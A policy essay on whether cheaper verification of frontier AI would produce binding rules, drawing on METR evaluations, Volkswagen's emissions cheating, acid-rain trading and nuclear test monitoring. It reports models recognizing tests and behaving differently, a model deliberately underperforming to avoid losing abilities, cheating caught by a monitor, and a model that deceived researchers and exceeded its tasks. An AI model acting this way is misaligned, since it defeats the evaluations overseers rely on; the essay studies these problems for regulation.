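Legislators can picture a task that takes an expert 14 hours, which makes a time horizon seem a better basis for a legal threshold, but the measurement is imprecise. METR averages the times of the people who completed each task and treats the average as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that if the human times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, time horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If a model's measured horizon were 14 hours, its true horizon could then be anywhere from 6 to 32 hours.

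The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. METR's method therefore seems good at measuring how fast AI is improving, but much worse at determining whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold.

The same proportional increase in hours doesn't always represent the same amount of progress either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Today's best models are well past that range, but there could be another range among longer tasks where difficulty barely rises with length, and there is less data on those tasks.

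Gregory Lewis makes a more general objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026). He argues that a higher score is decent evidence that one model is better than another, but doesn't show how much better. A small difference in score could reflect a large difference in ability or almost none. If he is right, a legislature can't choose a threshold from the scores alone. It has to find out what models at each level can do.

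Measuring what the rules care about is becoming harder. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* says the tasks behind its original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less. By November, in a paper with "getting harder to measure" in its title, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on newer tasks with checkable answers.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes a task that required judgment and that no program could mark. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. So although AI can do much of the reading and marking, agencies still need scarce human experts to design valid tests.

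### Models that recognize a test

The International AI Safety Report warned that some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly (AAP, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*). A good result may then show only how the model behaves in what looks like a test.

Published rates of how often models recognize tests depend on how researchers measure this. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models records of tests and of real use and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the actual test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. That September, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. This probably underestimates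 how often it recognized a test, since a model can notice signs of one without mentioning them. These figures are more than a year old, and current models are probably better at recognizing tests.

A model that recognizes a test may behave as it otherwise would, but it can also underperform deliberately. In a 2024 experiment by Apollo Research, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 99% of a set of arithmetic questions correctly under normal conditions, but only 34% after reading documents implying that a high score would lead its developers to remove some of its abilities. The situation was artificial and the model is old, so the result is weak evidence of how often this happens. But it means that a low score alone can't prove low ability, even when the tester has spent enough on elicitation.

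When a model recognizes that it is being tested, this mostly undermines findings that it is safe, especially those from tests of how it tends to behave when nobody is checking. Recognition is less of a problem for findings that a model can do something dangerous. An agent that breaks into a practice network is clearly able to do so, whether or not it recognized the test.

### How a road test caught Volkswagen

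Regulators have dealt before with a product that could detect when it was being tested. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognized the official emissions test, in which a car stands on rollers and follows a published pattern of speeds while the steering wheel barely moves. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected these signs and turned them down on the road.

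The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, gave West Virginia University about $50,000 to measure the emissions of three diesel cars in normal driving. The researchers put portable instruments in the cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly met the limit.

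The study came out in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year while California's regulator ran its own tests. The company confessed in September 2015, after American regulators threatened to withhold approval of its new models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and the scandal has cost Volkswagen more than €30 billion.

Volkswagen's cars passed the official tests, so running more of them would have found nothing, however cheap they were. The $50,000 study worked because it used a different test, under conditions the software treated as real driving. But the study alone didn't make Volkswagen confess; it also took a regulator with the power to keep its cars off the market.

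An AI version of the road test would compare a model's behavior in tests with a random sample of its real work. This is harder to arrange than a road test because anyone can rent a Passat, but the records of a model's work belong to the developer and its customers. An agency would need a legal right to see them and a way to protect people's privacy. The comparison could catch a model that breaks its instructions during everyday office work. It would be much less useful for catching help with biological weapons, because such help should be extremely rare in any sample and regulators can't wait for an attack to find out whether a test was right.

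Volkswagen's engineers also wrote their test-detecting software deliberately, which left documents and witnesses. A model can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone intending it, so investigators may find no such evidence.

### How much validity money can buy

Better tests exist, and most of them cost more because they involve people. The critics therefore overstate their case if they mean that all tests are worthless at any price.

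A *human baseline* is the score skilled people get on the same tasks as a model, and it helps evaluators interpret the model's score. Only 32% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed included one. The 71 expert attempts at METR's research-engineering tasks took at most 568 hours in total. At the $150 an hour METR has paid programmers in another study, that many hours would cost about $85,000.

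Having people attempt the tasks costs more as the tasks get longer. Three people each attempting 100 tasks that take 27 hours would cost about $1.2 million, six times the maximum computing bill for AISI's hacking suite in the earlier example. If time horizons grow tenfold in a year, the same exercise would cost $12 million, and each person would need almost seven working weeks per task. By the time they finished, a newer model would probably have replaced the one being tested.

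*Uplift trials* measure whether people do better with a model's help, which is often closer to what a rule is about. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 real programming tasks by 16 experienced developers. At about two hours per task and $150 an hour, their pay came to roughly $74,000. The developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster, but they had actually been 19% slower. So even the people using a tool can be wrong about how much it helps, and a fairly cheap trial revealed it. (By February 2026, METR thought that newer tools probably did speed developers up. It also had trouble recruiting people who were willing to work without AI.)

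Trials get expensive when few participants succeed at the task. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI and 10% can with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers need about 860 people, split evenly between the two groups. The 2025 biology trial had 153 participants. An agency could afford a trial of 860 people for an important model, but not for every release.

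Deeper access to a model helps evaluators check whether it is deliberately underperforming. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had another AI model review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely and caught many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). OpenAI's answers to a checklist also raised METR's confidence in its results, though an enforcer would have to verify those answers. METR expected its approach to need considerable further work as models became more capable.

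In autumn 2026, METR had unusually good access to Anthropic to examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain how to put it together. The access gave METR a better-informed opinion, but outsiders had little evidence to check it against.

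### Rules that need no ability test

Many rules can be enforced without benchmarks. For example, to decide whether a developer reported an incident on time, an inspector compares the date of the report with the date the company's staff learned of the incident. New York's law allows 72 hours. The dates may be hard to find, and the company may dispute them.

Records of promised tests, approvals by senior staff and protection against theft are similar. Security is especially well suited to testing because the agency can hire people to attack the developer's actual systems, with permission, and see whether they get in.

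However, a developer can keep perfect records of a worthless test. If its framework promises to run a particular virology quiz before each release, an auditor can confirm that the developer ran it, yet the public may be no safer. Rules on records are easy to enforce, but how much they protect people often depends on whether the underlying tests are valid. Incident and security rules are less exposed to this problem because they directly concern the incident or break-in.

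### What would persuade a court

An agency that wants to block a model may have to convince a judge. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published in October 2026, shows how hard that could be. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

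Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

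A failed safety test would rarely be enough under this standard. Suppose 5% of frontier models have a dangerous ability, and a test flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. The chance that a flagged model really has the ability is

(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30%

American civil courts usually require a claim to be more likely true than not, so this test alone would not be enough. If a second test with the same error rates also flags the model, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the chance that the claim is true rises to 77%. But two tests built from the same public questions would share many errors, so the chance would be lower.

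Federal judges also decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to hear. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, they have considered whether others can test the expert's method, whether it has a known error rate, and whether the field generally accepts it. Judges may be less strict in an urgent hearing, but a developer's lawyers could still make a strong case that the test is unreliable by pointing out that two governments got scores of 58% and 35% for the same model on the same scenarios.

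A demonstration would be stronger evidence in court than a benchmark score. If government experts can make the model break into a copy of a hospital network, and a court-appointed expert can repeat it, nobody needs to argue about what a benchmark measures. Internal documents are also strong evidence, particularly if they show that the company's own staff thought the model was dangerous.

Even a perfect demonstration shows only what a model can do. To show an *imminent* risk, Commerce would also need evidence that the safeguards would fail and that someone was likely to use the model for an attack soon. That evidence could come too late to prevent the attack. The developer, meanwhile, could tell the court exactly how much each week off the market would cost.

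Anthropic's standard would let a judge examine the evidence afresh, which I think is reasonable when tests are this unreliable, especially if the government might use its power to punish a company it dislikes. The requirement of imminent harm is much harder to defend. According to *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has promised to revise the draft's language on overriding state laws, and its head of federal affairs described the text as incomplete.

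The standard would also be expensive. Independent evaluators would have to notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the department would still have to make its own detailed case, so it would need its own testers. It could not rely much on the evaluators' reputation, because the draft lets them certify themselves. The FRONTIER Act would instead require them to have a license.

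The burden of proof matters as much as the quality of the tests. An inconclusive test leaves a model on the market if the government must prove that the model is dangerous, but keeps it off if the developer must prove that it is safe, as a drug company must before it sells a drug. A drug-style rule would give developers a strong reason to pay for better tests, but it could also block harmless models for years, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a highly capable model is safe.

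### Where cost is the limit, and where validity is

The main kinds of rule sort roughly as follows:

| What the rule requires | Main limit on checking it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report incidents on time | Cost | The evidence is in logs and messages, which take skilled people time to read |
| Run the promised tests and keep records | Cost | An auditor can check past events without judging the tests |
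| Protect the model from theft | Cost | Testers can attack the real systems |
| Keep hacking ability below a set level | Both | The tasks are fairly realistic, but long runs and human baselines are expensive |
| Don't give novices serious help with biological weapons | Both | Question tests are poor substitutes for trials, and large trials are expensive |
| Have safeguards that withstand attack | Both | A successful attack is conclusive, but a failed one shows only that those testers failed |
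| Don't release a model that would deceive its users or evade control | Validity | The model may behave differently in a test, and no known test settles the question |

When only cost limits enforcement of a rule, an agency with cheaper tools or more staff can check more. When test quality also limits it, the agency should spend some of any savings on better tests instead of more runs of the same ones. For example, if automation saved an agency $500,000 on hacking tests, running a saturated suite 20 more times would add little, while the same money could pay for human baselines on about 40 harder tasks of 27 hours each.

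For the last rule in the table, running today's tests more often mainly produces more results of uncertain meaning. Legislators could replace that rule with duties that inspectors can check, such as monitoring what agents do inside the company, keeping the logs and reporting every attempt to get around a restriction. A developer could fulfill all these duties and still release a model that deceives people, but the agency would have a chance of finding out afterwards.

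## Does cheaper checking lead to binding rules?

An agency can check duties like these only if a legislature has imposed them. A stronger claim is that cheaper checking would help get them imposed. In other fields, monitoring improved while governments argued over a rule, so there is some evidence on whether better monitoring leads to binding rules.

### The argument step by step

The argument goes like this:

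1. When checks are cheap, an agency can promise enforcement that it can afford to carry out.
2. Legislators then have a rule worth passing, because it will restrain careless companies as well as conscientious ones.
3. Each developer can accept the limit, because it can see that its rivals obey it too.

Cheaper compliance helps with the second step, since companies fight a cheap rule less hard. It does nothing for the first, because each check costs the agency as much as before. It also does little for the third. A developer that worries about a rival will accept a limit if

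(1 − *q*) × gain from shared restraint − *q* × loss from restraint alone > cost of complying

where *q* is the chance that the rival breaks the rule and gets away with it. Suppose a developer gains $600 million from a limit that everyone obeys, through fewer accidents and a less frantic race, and loses $1 billion if it holds back while its rival doesn't. If complying costs $100 million, the developer will accept the limit as long as *q* is below 31%. Making compliance free raises that to only 38%. A developer that puts *q* at 50% would still refuse, but a better check that cut *q* to 25% would win it over, even at the full cost of complying.

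(Cheaper compliance can also lower *q* a little, because the rival has less to gain from cheating. But the developer would have to take that on trust.)

The argument assumes that somebody will act on the results of the checks, and that the same checks cover every serious rival, including those in other countries.

### Acid rain: the rule paid for the monitors

In the 1980s, sulfur dioxide from American coal-fired power plants was causing acid rain in the Northeast, and Congress spent a decade arguing about new controls. Ellerman (2003), in *Ex Post Evaluation of Tradable Permits*, describes bills that would have halved emissions, largely by requiring big plants to install scrubbers, which remove sulfur from the smoke. Estimated costs ranged from $3.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. The Reagan administration opposed the bills, and none passed.

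The deadlock ended when the first Bush administration agreed to support large cuts if they were made through a market. Under the 1990 law, a plant must hand in one allowance for every ton of sulfur dioxide it emits, and it can buy allowances from plants that have cut their emissions more cheaply. With trading, the cost estimates fell to between $2.3 billion and $6 billion a year. In 1990 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected a cost of $6.1 billion, but two outside estimates in 1998 were $1.7 billion and $1.1 billion, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System and the Clean Air Act Amendments* (Chan, Stavins and colleagues, 2012). Much of that drop came from cheaper rail transport of low-sulfur coal, which Congress could not have counted on when it voted.

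The price of monitoring had little to do with the deadlock. The Energy Information Administration's *Electric Utility Phase I Acid Rain Compliance Strategies* estimated that a continuous monitor would cost about $850,000 to install and $425,000 a year to run. For the roughly 170 smokestacks in the program's first phase, that comes to about $145 million upfront and $72 million a year, which is small next to the billions in dispute.

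The monitors existed before the law, but most plants installed them because of it. The law, reproduced in EPA's *Title IV Acid Deposition Control* (2015), requires the equipment, and the plants' operators had to pay for it. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Acid Rain Legislation* later reported that 247 of the 292 units that needed monitors had approved ones.

Trading made compliance cheaper, but it depended on good monitoring, since a plant has no reason to buy allowances if it can simply report lower emissions. Cheaper compliance appears to have produced a binding rule here, the opposite of what the argument predicts, but that cheaper compliance itself relied on monitoring. Ellerman puts the cost of the monitors at about 7% of the direct cost of compliance, and operators' spending on them in effect reduced the other 93%.

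Once the monitors were in place, enforcement took little staff time. Burtraw (1996) reported almost complete compliance in the first year without any enforcement action. Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, counted nine enforcement cases about monitoring in ten years, which at around 40 hours of staff time each comes to about nine working weeks. Ellerman writes that EPA needed only a third as many people as a conventional program would.

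Two features of the law, apart from the price of monitors, help explain this. The first is an automatic fine for each excess ton, set well above the price of an allowance. In 2004, the owners of four units had to pay about $1.4 million for 465 tons of excess emissions, when the missing allowances would have cost $139,500. EPA generally didn't need to go to court to collect. The second is a rule that when a monitor fails, the plant has to report an estimate of its emissions, which is set higher the more often the monitor has been down. A plant therefore loses money by letting its monitor break. An AI law could treat missing test logs in a similar way.

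The cost of monitoring did matter for factories outside the program, which could volunteer to join and sell allowances if they cut their emissions. Few did, and those that considered it and declined cited the cost of monitoring as the biggest reason. At $150 an allowance, a factory would have had to sell about 2,800 a year just to cover the cost of running a monitor. Power plants that could volunteer early had to install monitors anyway, and more than 200 of their units joined. The cost of monitoring therefore kept out many of those who had a choice, though it hardly mattered where the law required monitoring. This is relevant to frontier models because most American arrangements for testing them are still voluntary.

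### China: automatic monitors exposed false readings

China had air-quality standards for decades before it had reliable readings. Local officials reported the pollution in their own cities, and high readings could count against them. Around 2014, the central government began replacing these reports with automatic monitors that sent data directly to Beijing.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared the pollution reported just before and just after 654 monitoring stations became automatic. Actual pollution would not be expected to jump on the day a station changed over, so a sudden change in the readings would point to earlier manipulation. Reported levels of PM10 (small airborne particles) rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. The study covered 123 cities, and the estimated change was positive in more than 70% of them, according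 to the American Economic Association's *Automating air pollution monitoring* (2022). The study also found more underreporting in poorer and more polluted cities, where officials presumably had the strongest reasons to hide pollution.

In China, the rule came first, and better checking made it harder to evade. The government had already decided to act on pollution but couldn't trust its own officials. The case is therefore good evidence for the first step of the argument but not for the second, because no legislature was waiting for cheaper monitors to pass a rule.

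The new data also changed what ordinary people did, but only because the readings were public. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose after automation, which suggests that people had been underestimating the danger.

Officials still cheated after air-quality monitoring was automated. In 2016, officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton gauze into the monitors' air intakes to lower the readings, and several of them went to prison.

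### Nuclear tests: a treaty that stopped where detection stopped

The strongest support for the argument comes from the Cold War. In 1958, American, British and Soviet negotiators began discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Each side wanted to know that the other would obey, which is a clear example of the argument's third step.

Experts meeting in Geneva that summer had proposed up to 170 monitoring stations on land and about ten ships, which they thought could detect explosions down to about five kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. New data soon showed that telling small underground explosions from earthquakes was harder than they had believed. An American physicist also calculated that a country could muffle a test by setting it off in a large cavern. The US government responded with a research program called Vela Uniform, which had spent roughly $250 million on seismology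 by the early 1970s.

Until seismology improved, somebody had to visit the site of a suspicious tremor to tell whether it was a nuclear test. By early 1963, the United States was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union would allow three. The two sides gave up on a complete ban. The treaty they signed that August covered roughly what each country could detect from outside the other's territory. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but still allowed them underground.

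Even in this case, the problem of inspection may have been partly an excuse for failing to agree. The Soviet Union considered inspections a cover for spying, and weapons designers on both sides wanted to keep testing.

The later history of the nuclear test ban fits this argument less well. By the early 1980s, prominent seismologists thought a good network could detect underground tests down to about one kiloton, but the Reagan administration declined to resume talks on a complete ban. Governments did not finish negotiating one until 1996, after the Cold War. The treaty's monitoring system, with more than 300 facilities planned, has cost about $1 billion, and it detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and the treaty has still not taken effect.

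The difficulty of detecting nuclear tests was probably a real limit on a test ban in 1963, but it was no longer the main one by the 1990s. Opponents in the Senate still argued that a country could hide a small test, but they also wanted to keep the option of testing American weapons, and better detection could not resolve that objection.

The superpowers could also check on each other without permission, which AI developers usually can't do. A seismometer in Norway can record an explosion in Russia, but a tester usually needs the developer's cooperation to examine a new model. Even if evaluations were free, an American company would learn little from them about a Chinese rival's unreleased models.

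### CAISI tested, and others decided

In 2026, the Trump administration imposed export controls that took Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models offline, then later allowed access again. CAISI seems to have tested the restricted model a few days before it went offline. According to Transformer, these tests had little influence on the outcome.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, formally made the decision. But Transformer traces it to a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary, his former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. The chief of staff and the Treasury secretary then pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. CAISI also played only a peripheral role when the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it.

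Outsiders can't tell what CAISI's head said in private meetings, so CAISI's influence may have been larger than it looked. Still, CAISI had tested the model before the decision. If Transformer's account is right, a cheaper test would have changed nothing, because no law required anyone in the government to consider the results.

In June, the administration also stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to two White House officials that month asking them to let CAISI resume publishing. He noted that its published work had warned American companies about security flaws in models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. His letter also describes an executive order of 2 June that required the Treasury and two security agencies to set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides when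 to share the results with developers and researchers.

So the government is still interested in testing, but it has moved an important part of it to agencies that keep their findings secret. The president can still use secret results, but developers can't use them to confirm that a competitor is obeying a limit, and voters can't use them as a reason to demand one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs on faith in institutions alone, but classified testing requires everyone outside the government to do roughly that.

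Britain's AISI has no regulatory powers either, but it seems to have more influence than CAISI. Transformer notes that AISI works with the national cyber security agency, and that its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none from CAISI. AISI's much larger budget probably helped, so funding may give an institute some influence by making its work too useful to ignore. It also helps if the government wants to listen to the institute.

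### OpenAI stopped a release by itself

A developer can also act on a test without a regulator's order. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

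*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. Outside tests are weakest at detecting these kinds of behavior, so OpenAI may have learned more from its own access than any public agency would have.

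The decision counts against the view that developers ignore their tests unless someone can fine them. The Hugging Face break-in was only a few months old, and another incident would have badly hurt OpenAI's reputation. But this is one case, and a biased one, since the public is more likely to hear about a model that a company shelves than about one released despite failing a test. OpenAI also gave up only weeks of sales, because it released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

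Anthropic or Google could read that OpenAI had held a model back, but they couldn't check how bad the results were, or whether OpenAI would do the same when it was further behind. An outside check could let competitors rely on a decision like this. That would support the third step of the argument, although the check would have to cover the next release as well.

### If checking cost a tenth as much

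Verification cost is only one explanation for weak rules. Others are that the agencies lack authority, that politicians don't want to act, and that developers lobby against anything strict. Each predicts something different if the cost of a sound check fell tenfold:

| Main obstacle | What should happen | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Agencies check most releases, and legislators restore the audit duties they dropped | Hacking tests are already cheap, but no American law limits hacking ability |
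| Authority | CAISI finishes more evaluations, and developers release their models on the same dates | CAISI's tests had little effect on the decisions of 2026 |
| Politics | Leaders use results that suit them, and new rules follow incidents instead of prices | People close to the president shaped the export controls |
| Industry opposition | Developers accept cheap audits but fight large fines and powers to block a release | OpenAI backs mandatory audits, while California and New York cut their fines tenfold before their laws took effect |

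The entry on hacking tests fits poorly with the cost explanation. If low prices led to rules, a rule on hacking would be one of the most likely to appear. A defender of that explanation could fairly reply that tokens are a small part of the total cost, and that skilled people and proper access are still scarce.

Legislators have also passed laws without waiting for cheap checks. California, New York and Illinois all regulated frontier developers before anyone had settled how to verify that a model is safe. But these laws mostly require documents, reports and adherence to the developer's own plan, which are easier to check than safety itself. This pattern resembles the 1963 treaty, but it also fits the industry explanation, because companies prefer such rules. It therefore doesn't show whether ease of checking or industry preference shaped the laws.

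Governor Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047 is a little more informative. His main stated objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. The veto was not based on the state being unable to afford checks.

The EU would be a better place than the United States to test the cost explanation, because its AI Office can already demand access to a model and fine the developer. If checks became ten times cheaper and the office still didn't demand access for a year or two, the cost explanation would look weak. The same inaction in the United States would be little evidence against it, since CAISI has neither power.

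The explanations can all be true at once, and then the obstacles multiply. In a simple case,

share of violations punished = share of releases checked × detection power × chance that the government acts

Suppose an agency checks 25% of releases, its checks find 70% of violations, and the government acts on 10% of the findings. The government then punishes fewer than 2% of violations. Checking every release raises this to 7%. Acting on 80% of the findings while still checking 25% of releases raises it to 14%, and doing both raises it to 56%. If cheaper checking lets the agency check every release, the increase in the share of violations punished is eight times as large when the government acts on 80% of findings as when it acts on 10%.

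Cheaper checking could lead to binding rules through public opinion, because it might reveal something alarming and give politicians a reason to act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects lawmaking on AI to come in bursts, after "some scary thing happens" or people get hurt. If he is right, cheap checks are most useful when they are developed before a burst, because legislators will use whatever is ready and could write a tested method of checking into law instead of a vague promise.

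### Cheap tests instead of strict rules

Cheaper checking could also make rules weaker. If a quick test costs almost nothing, a developer can offer to take it in place of a more expensive rule, such as a limit on what it may release. A politician can then point to the tests as proof that the government is dealing with the problem.

A partial rule that is easy to check may delay a full one, as may have happened with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. The treaty ended most of the radioactive fallout that had alarmed the public, and pressure for a complete ban faded. The United States then carried out about twice as many nuclear tests after the treaty as it had before, although the treaty did keep a great deal of radioactive material out of the air.

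Some American proposals for AI could lead to a similar trade. The draft Great American AI Act would require developers to hire licensed auditors but, as Transformer points out, not to follow their recommendations. It would also override some state laws, which lost it the support of most Democrats. The White House's September pact with developers has even weaker enforcement. President Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing," and his administration hasn't said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026).

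Monitoring can add to other rules without replacing them. The acid rain program added a national cap to local pollution limits that had been in force since the 1970s, and plants had to obey both. The second Bush administration later proposed lowering the cap on sulfur dioxide by two-thirds, but freeing the plants from a separate duty to use the best available pollution controls. Ellerman thought this might be a good trade, and some environmental groups strongly disagreed. Such a trade would be riskier with AI, because a model's tendency to deceive is much harder to measure than sulfur emissions.

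The safest way to keep a test from becoming a substitute for a binding rule is to write the consequences of its result into law in advance. EPA's fines worked partly because the statute set them, which left officials little discretion and made the fines harder to change than if the agency had set them in its own rules. An AI law could likewise set automatic fines for violations that are hard to dispute, such as a missing audit, a late incident report or a release before the promised tests were finished. It would have to leave more room for judgment when the evidence is a test score.
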